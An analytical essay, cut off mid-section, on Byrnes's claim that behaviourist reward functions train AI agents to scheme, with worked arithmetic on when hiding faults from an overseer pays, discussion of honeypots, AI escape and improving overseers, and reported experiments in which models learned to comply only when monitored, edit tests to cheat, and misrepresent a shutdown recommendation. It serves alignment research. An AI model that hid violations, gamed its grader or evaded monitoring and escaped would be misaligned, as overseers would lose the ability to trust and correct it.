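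The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat at coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so for gpt-oss-120b at least, learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the model more willing to do what the grader rewards more generally. Redwood had formed a similar impression while training the two models, that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

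## What makes a reward function behaviourist

The boat in *CoastRunners* earned points by hitting targets, and the agent in the platform game earned reward by reaching a coin. Neither agent's reward depended on what went on inside it. Byrnes calls reward functions like these behaviourist. His claim about scheming covers only behaviourist rewards, so applying it requires knowing which reward functions count as behaviourist.

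A behaviourist reward is a function R(*s*, *a*) of the state of the world *s* and the agent's action *a*. A non-behaviourist reward, R(*s*, *a*, *h*), also depends on the agent's internal state *h*, such as what it is thinking about. A reward function is non-behaviourist if two agents that behave identically in identical surroundings could receive different rewards for thinking different things.

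A behaviourist reward function depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, so a thought can affect the reward only by affecting those things. Suppose two sales agents each promise a customer that a roof will last ten years, and both roofs do. One agent believed the promise, while the other expected leaks and wanted the commission. A behaviourist reward function must give both the same reward. Byrnes notes in *The technical alignment problem* that the standard formalisms allow only this kind of reward function. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent with incomplete information, the agent's thoughts are not an input to the reward function.

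The definition works only if *s* leaves out the agent's thinking. A computer's memory is physically part of the world, but if *s* included it, every reward function could count as behaviourist. *h* shouldn't include everything inside the agent's casing either. For example, a robot might get more reward for recharging when its battery is low, and this reward is still behaviourist because the battery's charge isn't part of the robot's thinking.

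A reward may also depend on the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that Markov rewards, which are calculated from the current state and action alone, can't express some tasks. If a designer wants a robot to enter the kitchen only after wiping its wheels, the reward may need a record of earlier steps. Such a reward doesn't fit the simple formula, but it is still behaviourist because anyone who had watched the robot could calculate it.

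A behaviourist reward function remains behaviourist when the agent has a critic. The critic of a planning agent rates imagined plans, so its output depends on the agent's thoughts, but those ratings are only estimates of future reward, which the critic learned to make from the reward function.

Byrnes expects an agent trained this way to end up caring about behaviour and its effects rather than about its own motives. If it earns reward for saying things it believes, it will eventually say something it only 95 percent believes and earn just as much, then something it 90 percent believes. The critic gradually learns that the reward depends on the statement, not the belief. This is plausible as long as the overseer can't tell doubtful statements from sincere ones. If doubtful statements turn out false more often and the overseer notices, the agent has a reason to keep checking its beliefs, though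 only as a means to reward.

*Reward Function Design* (2025), also by Byrnes, gives an everyday example of the alternative. Someone who sees a big spider and shuts their eyes still feels bad because they believe the spider is nearby. If the brain penalised only the sight of spiders, the penalty would stop, and the person would learn that shutting their eyes solves the problem. Byrnes takes the example to show that a belief can trigger a real penalty in the brain. However, a critic that predicted a bite could produce the same unease, so the example is better as an illustration than as proof that human rewards work this way.

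### The comparison with psychology

Byrnes took the name from behaviourism, a school of psychology influential in the early and middle twentieth century. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* describes the school as rejecting all discussion of thoughts and feelings and studying only an animal's visible behaviour, which Byrnes admits is a bit of a caricature. Behaviourists' views were more varied than that. B. F. Skinner, the best-known later behaviourist, accepted that people have private thoughts but refused to treat them as the causes of behaviour.

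The comparison with behaviourism fits the reward function, which takes the same evidence a behaviourist would record, but not the agent. Behaviourism was a view about how to explain animals, whereas Byrnes's term describes the inputs to one component of an AI. The agent he has in mind has a model of the world, makes plans and wants things. He worries that two agents could behave alike for years and want very different things, a possibility that a strict behaviourist would have had trouble stating.

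### Rewarding outcomes and rewarding approved outputs

Byrnes finds two traditions of reward design in AI, and both are behaviourist.

One approach to reward design developed in work on game-playing agents. The designer picks an outcome, such as a high score or a won race, and rewards the agent for achieving it. Good behaviour is supposed to follow from a good choice of outcome. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the same idea to language models, with passed tests as the outcome.

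The other tradition produced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which good behaviour is supposed to follow from accurate and comprehensive labelling of examples. The reward model, a classifier trained on those labels, takes only text as input, so it scores identical replies to the same prompt identically.

Byrnes stresses in *Foom & Doom 2* that programmers write reward functions in code rather than in natural language. A commenter under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) points out that AI companies have partly got round this by writing a specification or constitution in ordinary prose, which a second language model interprets to produce the reward. Such a document can require sincerity, but as long as the second model reads only the replies, a sincere reply and an insincere one with the same words get the same reward.

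### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Prominent defenders of the outcome tradition include David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that future agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from their own experience. Byrnes agrees with that forecast, but in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) he disputes their plan for steering such agents.

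Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable facts about the world, such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network over time. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because the upper level optimises the user's feedback and the lower level optimises the measurements.

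Byrnes admits that the description is vague and offers his best reading of it. On that reading, the reward is something like

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀,

where each *x* is a measurement and each *w* is a weight. Two buttons marked "good" and "bad" train a small learning system to set the weights. The measurements and the buttons are all part of the world, so the reward is behaviourist at both levels.

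The agent that forces its user to exercise forever came from the fitness goal. In Byrnes's other examples, an agent could attach a wearable tracker to a paint shaker if the tracker counts the steps, or drug the user if drugged sleep counts as sleep. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could make copies of itself that earn or steal money around the world. They might spend the money on tutors or language research, or on bribing whoever runs the exam.

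Silver answered stories of this sort in a podcast by imagining a system whose overall goal is human well-being. If it made so many paperclips that people became distressed, their distress would lead it to choose a different combination of measurements. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness could force people to produce them, or alter people so that they produced more. He calls the space of adjustable weights "a 100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every setting would give a dangerous reward function.

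The snake-pit argument is too quick. Weights that change whenever people complain could produce better behaviour than any fixed setting, if the complaints arrive in time and the agent cannot prevent them. Those conditions would probably hold for a weak agent, but they are much less safe to assume for the superhuman agents that Silver and Sutton predict. Their sketch includes nothing to stop such an agent from controlling the feedback. So Byrnes is right that the proposal leaves the problem unsolved, but he has not shown that no system of adjustable rewards could work.

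Most of his examples also don't depend on the reward being behaviourist. The paint shaker works because the step counter is bad, and a better one would stop it. Forced exercise works because the reward doesn't measure consent, which designers could try to add. A behaviourist reward matters when one agent helps the user because it cares about them and another helps because it hasn't yet found a trick like the paint shaker. Better measurements of the user can't distinguish the two agents until the second one finds such a trick.

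### Borderline cases

Curiosity rewards are Byrnes's example of a non-behaviourist reward in mainstream research. Researchers have used them for games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things correctly before scoring, so an agent that learns only from points has almost nothing to learn from. A curiosity reward instead rewards the agent for encountering something new or surprising. One version uses −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent's model of the world assigned to what happened next. If two agents enter the same room, and one assigned its contents a probability of 0.9 while the other assigned them 0.1, they receive rewards of about 0.11 and 2.30, even if they behave identically. This reward is therefore non-behaviourist. Another version gives more reward for places the agent has seldom visited. An observer could count the visits without knowing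 anything about the agent's thoughts, so that version is behaviourist, although Byrnes puts curiosity and novelty rewards in the same category.

A reward from a grader that reads a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, is harder to classify, but it is also behaviourist. The chain of thought is output that the model produces one token at a time, just like the answer, and reinforcement learning can train the model to write different reasoning. Two models could write the same innocent reasoning and earn the same reward even if their internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each token, differed in important ways. On difficult problems, the grader is partly reading the model's thoughts, because the model may need the written steps to reach its answer. The chain of thought gives the grader more evidence than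 the answer alone, as long as the writing reflects the computation that produces the answer.

A reward from a probe on those activations is non-behaviourist. A probe is a small classifier that estimates something about a network from its internal numbers, such as the probability that the model is deceiving someone. If an answer earns 2 points and the developers subtract 5 times the probe's estimate, a model with an estimate of 0.1 receives 1.5 and one with an estimate of 0.9 receives −2.5, even if both wrote the same words. Byrnes describes a similar arrangement for brain-like AGI, in which an interpretability system examines the part of the AGI that generates thoughts and directly influences the reward. A probe makes the reward non-behaviourist only if it detects something the text doesn't already reveal and its estimate enters the reward. If the probe only sends a warning to the developers,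 the reward function doesn't change.

The penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, β log[π(y) / π₀(y)], doesn't fit neatly into either formula. Suppose the pretrained model gave a certain reply a probability of 0.05, and two models trained from it both write that reply. If one now gives the reply a probability of 0.5 and the other still gives it 0.05, only the first is penalized. The penalty therefore depends on a probability that can't be read off a single reply. But an observer could estimate that probability by sampling many replies to the same prompt, because it describes how the model tends to behave. Two models with the same tendencies receive the same penalty whatever their reasons, so for the purposes of Byrnes's argument the penalty is behaviourist. Byrnes himself describes the restraint in RLHF as a limit on the strength of weight updates, which concerns how the model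 learns from reward more than what it is rewarded for.

In the last case, a manager praises an AI assistant only when its apology seems sincere. The manager is thinking about *h*, but all the evidence comes from *s* and *a*, namely the words, the timing and the assistant's past conduct. A perfect imitation of sincerity would earn the same praise, so the reward is behaviourist, however perceptive the manager is. Praise for a human assistant is different because the assistant's own brain turns it into reward, and Byrnes thinks how it does so depends on what the assistant is thinking.

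### Non-behaviourist rewards can be dangerous too

The distinction concerns which facts can affect the reward, and it doesn't determine what an agent will learn. If a sincere agent and a scheming one behave identically, a behaviourist reward function gives them the same reward, so it favours neither. Byrnes needs his further premises, about violations that the overseer misses, to argue that training favours scheming.

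Byrnes calls non-behaviourist reward functions "our only hope" for brain-like AGI, but he doesn't think that being non-behaviourist makes a reward safe. In the comments under the "Behaviorist" post, he accepts that his pessimistic argument applies equally to some of them, such as curiosity. A curiosity reward, which rewards surprise, depends on the agent's thoughts, but on a feature of them unrelated to honesty or kindness. By 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he was stressing that the reward has to point at the right thing, such as a belief that others are happy.

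Curiosity makes Byrnes's problem harder. He suggests in the third post of the *Intro* series that an AGI may need curiosity to become intelligent, so developers would have to decide when to turn it off. He worries that they could find the right moment only by trial and error, with AGIs that might already be deceiving them and trying to escape from the tests.

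## Why punishing bad behaviour may teach an agent not to get caught

Byrnes's case that training favours scheming rests on the violations that the overseer misses, and it comes down to a comparison of average rewards.

Suppose an agent that writes software has a rule to report every fault it knows about. Reporting a fault earns 0. Hiding one makes the work look better, which earns +1 if the overseer misses the fault and −10 if the overseer finds it. If *p* is the chance of detection, hiding a fault is worth on average

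(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p.

This is positive whenever *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Whether a penalty ten times the size of the gain is enough to stop an agent from hiding faults depends on how finely its critic distinguishes one violation from another. Suppose the overseer finds half of the hidden faults in the main part of the program but only 2 percent of those in obscure corners, and the agent comes across both kinds equally often. A critic with a single concept of "hiding a fault" learns from the average detection rate of 26 percent. It gives hiding a fault a value of −1.86, so the agent reports everything. A critic that can predict detection learns a value of −4.5 for hiding faults in the main part and +0.78 for hiding those in obscure corners, so its agent reports the first kind and hides the second.

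The critic that predicts rewards more accurately makes the agent behave worse, even though the overseer and penalties are the same. Training also favours that critic, both for its accuracy and because its agent gets more reward, averaging 0.39 per fault instead of 0. An agent that could foresee detection perfectly could fit every reward with two weights, +1 for hiding a fault and −11 for detection. It would then assign a positive value to hiding a fault, and only the prospect of detection would deter it.

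Byrnes describes the same split without numbers in *Self-dialogue*. An AGI whose rewards depend so heavily on getting caught will learn in detail what gets caught. It ends up with two concepts of rule-breaking, one that seems good to it and one that seems bad, and punishing the bad kind doesn't make the good kind seem worse. The AGI need not think of the good kind as "the kind nobody notices", at least at first. But Byrnes expects it to notice the pattern eventually, just as someone who has enjoyed twenty dishes with cashews eventually notices that they like cashews.

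The optimist in the dialogue replies that the AGI could also come to value following rules for its own sake, since that usually earns reward, just as people keep checking their phones for "likes" although most checks bring none. The pessimist answers that "don't get caught" predicts reward better, so blocking will gradually stop the AGI from valuing rule-following for its own sake, as happened with the rubbish and the button.

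A person who breaks a norm sees somebody scowl before anything worse happens, and so learns to fear the scowl. The other voice concedes to the optimist that an AGI might receive its penalties with no warning and no visible overseer. It could then dislike cheating that leaves evidence without ever thinking about who would find the evidence. Both voices agree that this is the best case and that it's still very bad, since such an AGI has nothing against cheating that leaves no evidence.

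### Unequal and equal rewards

The example depends on some violations escaping notice and on those violations earning more reward than compliance. If hiding a fault earned 0 when the overseer missed it, the same as reporting it, its average reward would be −10*p* and the agent could never gain by hiding anything. An agent learns to break a rule from an overseer's mistakes only where breaking it saves effort or raises the score. Breaking a rule often does one or the other, because designers seldom need a rule against something that brings no advantage.

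If the overseer instead watches every training episode and catches every violation, "do no wrong" and "do not get caught" both predict −10 for a violation and 0 for compliance, so the rewards don't favour either rule. How the agent behaves when nobody is watching will depend on something else, such as the dispositions it had before training or the kind of rule its algorithm learns most easily.

Byrnes's third premise concerns unequal rewards, and he doubts that developers can avoid them. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that an agent can't learn to follow rules except by sometimes breaking them, and that no overseer will catch every borderline case. Real training would probably give equal rewards for grave violations and unequal ones for petty violations, because developers can watch closely for attempts to escape from the laboratory but can hardly catch every flattering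 phrase or convenient omission. Much then depends on whether a taste for petty violations spreads to grave ones, which is Byrnes's fourth premise.

### Catching more violations

Better supervision can raise the overall detection rate and still leave a kind of violation that almost always succeeds. In the software example, an overseer who starts to catch every hidden fault in the main part of the program raises the rate from 26 to 51 percent, but hiding an obscure fault is still worth +0.78 to the agent. The agent's choice depends on the chance of detection for the violation it is considering rather than on the overall rate.

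An overseer can do better by being unpredictable. Suppose a specialist checks one in eight programs, chosen at random, line by line and finds any fault hidden in them. Every hidden fault then has at least a 12.5 percent chance of detection, so hiding one is worth at most −0.375. The overseer still misses most of the obscure faults, but the agent can't predict which ones, and a critic that averages over many attempts will learn that hiding any of them has negative value. Byrnes repeatedly points out that detection will never be 100 percent perfect, but his argument also requires the misses to follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

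The specialist can find a fault because it is a definite thing in the code. But someone can read a misleading emphasis, or an answer slanted to please them, and not recognise it as a violation. The chance of detecting violations like these may be close to zero, no matter how many programs the overseer audits. Byrnes lists flattery and choices of how to describe things among the behaviour that overseers won't reliably catch.

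Heavier penalties can deter violations that are less likely to be detected. If an undetected violation gains *g* and a detected one loses *L*, then violating raises the agent's expected reward when the chance of detection is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). With a gain of 1, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 lowers that threshold from 9 percent to about 0.1 percent. But no penalty deters a violation that is never detected, and heavy penalties also discourage honest work if the overseer sometimes punishes it by mistake. If the overseer wrongly punishes one honest piece of work in a thousand, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the average reward for honest work by 1, as much as an undetected violation gains. An agent trained that way would learn to avoid anything that resembles a violation, including much of what its designers want it to do.

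The overseer might also be a classifier trained on examples that people labelled as good or bad, in the hope that with enough examples it will recognise new kinds of violation. Byrnes thinks this is probably worse than a human overseer. Trained classifiers give strange outputs for inputs unlike their training examples, and reinforcement learning will find and exploit those inputs.

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to exploit loopholes in its reward function without the agent looking for them. In *Self-dialogue*, an AI enjoys watching films of happy people because they happen to trigger its reward. It starts making its own films and, while adjusting the settings, finds that certain textures make a film extraordinarily pleasing. The AI plans to produce some result *X* but accidentally produces something slightly different. The reward function scores the accident higher than *X*, which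 updates the critic, so the AI aims for the accident next time. If this happens often enough, the AI moves towards making whatever the reward function most overrates, without ever planning to deceive it.

Developers could subtract a penalty for anything unfamiliar, but Byrnes objects that this would also stop the AI from having new ideas. A commenter under the post proposes a more flexible penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the reward estimate, and suggests subtracting five standard deviations as a rule of thumb. A plan with an estimated reward of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 would then score −2. If a small, safe experiment reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, the same plan would score 5.5 and could go ahead. This answers much of Byrnes's objection, but it helps less with the detection problem, because a cover-up that looks just like ordinary good work would not make the reward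 estimate more uncertain.

### Tests that tempt the agent

Developers can also set traps called honeypots. They give the AI what looks like an unguarded chance to copy itself onto the internet, and punish it if it tries.

Such tests could make the AI afraid to act, because any opportunity might be a trap. Byrnes sets this effect aside because his claim is about what the AI would do if it felt sure of getting away with it. He also expects very powerful AIs to tell traps from real opportunities. The tests could instead be meant to change what the AI wants, so that after enough failed attempts it no longer wishes to escape, but Byrnes thinks this won't work.

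His example is a man in prison who tries to escape a few times, gets caught and is harshly punished. Later there is a riot. The guards are dead, the front door is open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners to a country that won't send them back. Nobody expects him to sit in the empty prison until the police come to lock him up again. The punishments taught him which attempts fail, but they didn't remove his wish to escape.

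Byrnes explains the mistake with scones. He likes good scones, and if he buys a lousy one, he learns that this particular scone was lousy, not that good scones don't exist. Next time he inspects the texture more carefully before he buys. An AI caught in a trap would likewise decide that this had not been a good opportunity to misbehave, and it would get better at recognising good ones.

Both examples start with an existing want. The prisoner wanted to be free before he was punished, and no punishment changes the drives behind that wish. The scone buyer has eaten good scones, whereas someone who had bought fifty scones, all of them lousy, would probably stop buying them. An AI's wants come from training, so the examples apply to it only if it has already been rewarded for violations its developers failed to catch.

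The optimist in *Self-dialogue* argues, roughly, that developers could catch every attempt at bad behaviour while an AGI is weak, because a weak AGI can't tell a trap from a real opportunity. By the time it could tell the difference, it might refuse to experiment with deception for the same reason that people refuse addictive drugs. The pessimist answers that developers might catch every attempt to escape but would miss some flattery and minor manipulation, which would be enough to make undetected wrongdoing seem good to the AGI. The pessimist's argument is the better one, and it relies more on petty violations than the prisoner example suggests.

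Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, also thinks the value of such tests depends on when developers use them. His example in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023) is an AI that earns reward for collecting gold coins and comes to want as many coins as possible over all time, although its developers wanted it to collect coins only during the current training episode. Before it understands that it is in training, the developers can offer it a chance to give up coins now for more coins later. It will accept, and training can penalise the choice. Once it understands its situation, it may turn down the offer so that training doesn't change its goal, which makes a refusal weak evidence that the goal has gone.

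Even an AI that wants to escape may rarely try if real opportunities are rare and penalties are heavy. Suppose only one apparent opportunity in a hundred is real and the rest are traps. If escaping brings a gain of 1 and falling for a trap brings a penalty of 10, the AI should act only if it is more than 10/11, or 91 percent, sure that the opportunity is real. It starts from odds of 99 to 1 against, so it needs evidence more than 990 times as likely in a real opportunity as in a trap. With a penalty of 1,000, it needs evidence more than 99,000 times as likely. An AI might never see evidence that strong during training, in which case it would never get a reward for a successful escape.

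This objection is weaker against Byrnes's narrow claim than it looks from the numbers. The numbers explain why the AI would hold back, but it could still want to escape. Any liking for escape would have to come from other experiences, since the AI has never been rewarded for escaping. Byrnes still recommends that programmers use traps to check whether their main plan has worked.

### Overseers that improve with the agent

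An agent that learns to predict its overseer is a bigger problem if the overseer stays the same. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about training on a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano had in mind, but his best guess is that AI assistants would help people notice misbehaviour and would become more capable as the agent did.

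He originally replied that the assistants would still miss some violations, and that they would be scheming too, because they would have been trained in the same way as the agent.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered both objections in the comments. He said the assistants only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which is a much lower bar than perfection, though still a high one. He also accused Byrnes of assuming that the hostile AI has no weaknesses while every helpful AI is full of them, and told him to "pick an assumption and stick with it". Trustworthy assistants, he argued, could come from a process that starts with a person who isn't scheming. That person oversees a first AI, which helps to oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. Shah didn't claim that this would clearly work, only that Byrnes's two objections to it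 were weak.

Byrnes accepted that the second answer was a valid counterargument to what he had written, although he doubts the step-by-step scheme for other reasons. He rewrote the passage the next day and again about a week later. In the revised "Behaviorist" post, he concedes that AI assistants might keep an equally powerful agent from getting very far from flattery through manipulation to mind control, but he maintains that an agent trained by imperfect assistants will still want not to get caught, and will still escape if it is sure it can. He also still says, in brackets, that the assistants would be scheming too if nobody has solved the problem.

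The worked example suggests that Shah is closer to the truth about imperfect overseers. There, "can't systematically exploit" naturally means that the agent knows of no kind of violation whose chance of detection is below 1/11. Suppose the assistants catch 20 percent of every kind, with no pattern to the ones they miss. They are far from perfect, since four violations in five still earn reward. Each undetected violation raises the critic's estimate a little, each detected one lowers it much more, and the estimate settles around −1.2. The critic never learns to assign a positive value to undetected violations, because it can't tell beforehand which ones they will be.

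Byrnes's conclusion would still follow if a capable agent could always find some pattern in what the assistants miss, which is a serious possibility. The agent gets a very large number of attempts and can learn from reward about any hole the assistants leave open. The assistants can learn from those attempts only when somebody discovers them. One commenter compares the plan to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and another, trained against it, tries to detect them. Such pairs were notoriously difficult to train because one side kept winning, and the commenter would want a way to tell whether the agent had started to outgrow its reward function. Whether the overseers can keep up depends on the particular agents and overseers, so we can't settle it from the definition of a behaviourist reward.

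### Simpler rules and the number of possible goals

Another hope is that the agent will learn to be honest because honesty is simpler. Learning algorithms may tend towards simpler rules, and "follow the rules" is shorter than "follow the rules except when nobody will notice".

Byrnes replies that existing agents learn exceptions when exceptions predict reward. MuZero's critic, for example, can learn that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad except when the ghosts turn blue. He adds that a preference for simplicity could decide between two rules that predict reward equally well, but the rule without the exception predicts reward less well if the AI has seen for itself that undetected violations are rewarded.

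An example with invented odds shows when this reply works. Suppose a learner initially favours the shorter rule by a million to one, and each reward for an undetected violation is four times as likely under the longer rule. Ten such rewards cancel the initial preference, since 4¹⁰ is slightly more than a million. A preference for simplicity is therefore weak protection when rewards are unequal. When rewards are equal, the learner never gets this evidence for the longer rule, so the odds stay at a million to one. Neural networks don't literally calculate odds like this, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures.

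In his report, Carlsmith considers whether simplicity might instead favour scheming, which he defines more narrowly than Byrnes does, as performing well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, because an AI that wants anything in the distant future first has to get through training with its goal intact. An AI that performs well for any other reason needs a fairly specific goal, such as being helpful. The counting argument is that, since many more goals produce schemers than well-behaved AIs, training seems more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal. The simplicity argument adds that, among so many goals, training can arrive at a very simple one.

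Carlsmith doesn't fully rely on either argument. He prefers what he calls a hazy version, in which there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid it. He thinks a simpler goal would save very little, because a capable AI needs concepts such as honesty in any case. In a rough calculation, he estimates that it would save at most a millionth of the AI's parameters, whereas a schemer's extra reasoning might use a thousandth of its computation. Overall, he gave about a 25 percent chance that ordinary training methods would turn a capable, goal-directed AI that understands its situation into a schemer.

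Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible ones. The number of functions that get those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of them get nearly all the other problems wrong. If counting were a reliable guide, the network would memorise its examples and fail on new problems, but in practice networks learn to add.

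Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that are almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these networks are close to those of networks that do well on new examples, yet ordinary training doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely, because the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a die lands on each of its six faces equally often, but someone who treated every orientation in space as equally likely would expect it to sometimes come to rest on a corner.

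Commenters under the essay defend a weighted form of the argument. Simple functions correspond to many more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones do, so counting settings instead of functions correctly predicts that networks learn to add. One commenter describes counting and simplicity as two ways of making the same argument. A specification that leaves the goal blank, to be filled with random content, is shorter than one that names "helpfulness", and almost anything that fills the blank will be a bad goal. This answers the parody, but the argument still depends on which goals are simple for a trained network, and nobody has worked that out.

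Belrose and Pope also argue briefly that training works against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, which is much too confident. They have refuted one reason to expect scheming, but that doesn't by itself make scheming improbable, and their own reasons for thinking it improbable need evidence that the essay doesn't supply. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) revisits the dispute for the goals of superintelligent systems.

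None of this applies to training with unequal rewards. Byrnes argues that reward favours one particular bad motive, not that bad goals are numerous. If anything, the addition example supports his argument, because it shows that networks find the pattern behind their training signal.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls the platform-game agent that ran past the coin, another case of equal rewards. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though many bizarre rules would also have fitted those levels. The corresponding remedy for scheming would be the tempting tests again, a small share of episodes that seem unwatched but in which the overseer still punishes violations. However, the coin agent had no idea that anyone was testing it, so the remedy may not work on an agent that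 suspects a test.

### An experiment with equal rewards

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested the case of equal rewards in *Training Natural Schemers*. They gave Kimi K2.6, an open language model, several traits that might plausibly emerge from ordinary training: a goal of helping all its users as much as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the material they used included instructions to behave differently when unobserved.

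They then trained it by reinforcement learning to follow company policies that made it less helpful. In the sales setting, the policy was to push an expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. In the programming setting, the model had to skip the checks on code written for users who didn't pay. In the third setting, it had to pass questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. The model could see from a file whether anyone was monitoring the session, and a policy document included a warning that violations found in a review could get it taken out of service.

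During training, the file always said that the session was monitored. Complying always and complying only when watched therefore earned exactly the same reward. Afterwards, the researchers compared how often the model complied in watched and unwatched sessions. The gap between the two rates grew in all three settings:

| Setting | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|
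| Sales | 10 points | 95 points | 6 to 39 points, depending on the run |
| Programming | 1 point | 61 points | none |
| Sensitive questions | 18 points | 43 points | none |

The figures for the main model are averages over four training runs with varied results. One programming run stopped early with a gap of only 2 points, while the gaps in the runs on sensitive questions ranged from 26 to 71 points.

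The model's written reasoning suggests why this happened. When it complied before reinforcement learning, it usually did so because a reviewer was watching and it could not help future users if it were taken out of service. Reinforcement learning strengthened both the compliance and the reasoning that had produced it, as Turner's account of reward would predict. A classifier found reasoning about oversight in 2 to 26 percent of the watched sessions before training and in 92 to 100 percent afterward.

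The control was the same base model without the implanted traits, but it had also been taught how to use the tools and what oversight means. When it complied, it mostly did so because that was the policy, and this motive carries over to unwatched sessions. On sensitive questions, it complied whether or not anyone was watching. The comparison is less informative in the programming setting, because the control rarely opened the file that showed whether it was being watched. The gap in the sales setting seems to come from runs in which compliance had not yet spread to unwatched sessions. The control also received far less preparatory training than the main model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the traits' content from the effect of the amount of training.

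These results support Byrnes's second premise, that behaviourist rewards can't separate "do no wrong" from "do not get caught", but only for training in which the overseer sees everything. They don't test his third premise. No run rewarded an undetected violation, and the control suggests that, when rewards are equal, the outcome depends on the motives a model already has. The researchers chose motives they expected to lead to this behaviour, and used the wordings of users' requests that brought it out most clearly. The violations were also benign, since the model broke the rules to serve its users better.

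Longer training sometimes narrowed the gap. In smaller samples taken during training, the average gap on sensitive questions fell from about 42 points at the stopping point to about 10 by step 18 of 20, as the model began to comply in unwatched sessions too. In the sales setting, the gap stayed at about 95 points. In both settings, complying in all sessions earned the same reward as complying only in watched ones, so equal rewards don't reliably lead to either rule.

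Mitrani Hadida and colleagues repeated only the sales setting with other models, and the results were mixed. With Qwen3.8-27B, three of four runs ended with gaps of at least 96 points, but in one of the two runs whose reasoning the researchers classified, the model mostly complied out of respect for the policy. With the larger Qwen3.5-397B, the gap was 31 points before reinforcement learning and 25 after. The effect didn't appear in Nvidia's Nemotron models.

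What the main model learned transferred between the three settings. A model trained in any one of them showed a gap in the other two, averaging between 42 and 92 points. The learned behaviour did not transfer to tests of self-preservation. In one of these tests, the model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended shutting it down and replacing it. Before reinforcement learning, the model misrepresented the recommendation in 13 percent of trials, usually citing disruption to the executives it served. Afterwards, it did so in 4.5 to 11 percent.

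## From small undetected violations to seeking power

Most of the violations an agent gets away with will be petty, so Byrnes has to explain why an agent that has learned to like them would also want to take power. He gives two reasons. First, money, computing power and outside help would serve almost any goal. Second, likings generalise, so an agent that likes a small thing will tend to like the idea of a bigger thing of the same kind.

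### The child on the climbing frame

Byrnes illustrates the second reason with a boy who climbs trees and would like to go to outer space. In the comments under the “Behaviorist” post, he compares the climb to an AI breaking a rule, perhaps trivially, without getting caught, and the thrill of being high up to the reward the AI earns. The trip to space corresponds to the AI secretly sending out a copy of itself to gather power. To keep the boy from wanting to go to space, somebody would have to follow him around and stop him from ever climbing a hill or looking over a precipice. Byrnes thinks it would be just as hard to police an AI so well that it never earns reward for breaking the spirit of a rule.

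The analogy makes it plausible that an AI would want to escape, but the AI could want this without planning to do it. The boy can want to go to space without making any effort to get there, and Byrnes says only that the boy would like it "other things equal". An AI with a similar wish might take an easy opportunity to escape but never look for one. That would be enough for the narrowest form of Byrnes's claim. But scheming includes looking for opportunities, and the AI would need some reason to spend effort on escaping.

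It's also unclear whether the liking would grow with the size of the violation. The boy enjoys height, and a mountain has more of it than a tree. But an agent that hides a fault in its software earns reward because the work looks better. Suppose it earns 1 for this, honest work of the same apparent quality also earns 1, and a pointless violation earns 0. A critic that weighs the two features separately will learn a weight of 1 for "the work looks good" and 0 for "I broke a rule and nobody noticed". The agent then has no liking for rule-breaking that could grow into a liking for coups, but it has no aversion to coups either, and would launch one if that made its work look better.

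So the second reason mainly explains why nothing would hold the AI back, and the first has to explain its motive. There is little direct evidence about how far such habits spread. The experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues doesn't test Byrnes's claim directly, because it never rewarded an undetected violation.

### Power as a means to other ends

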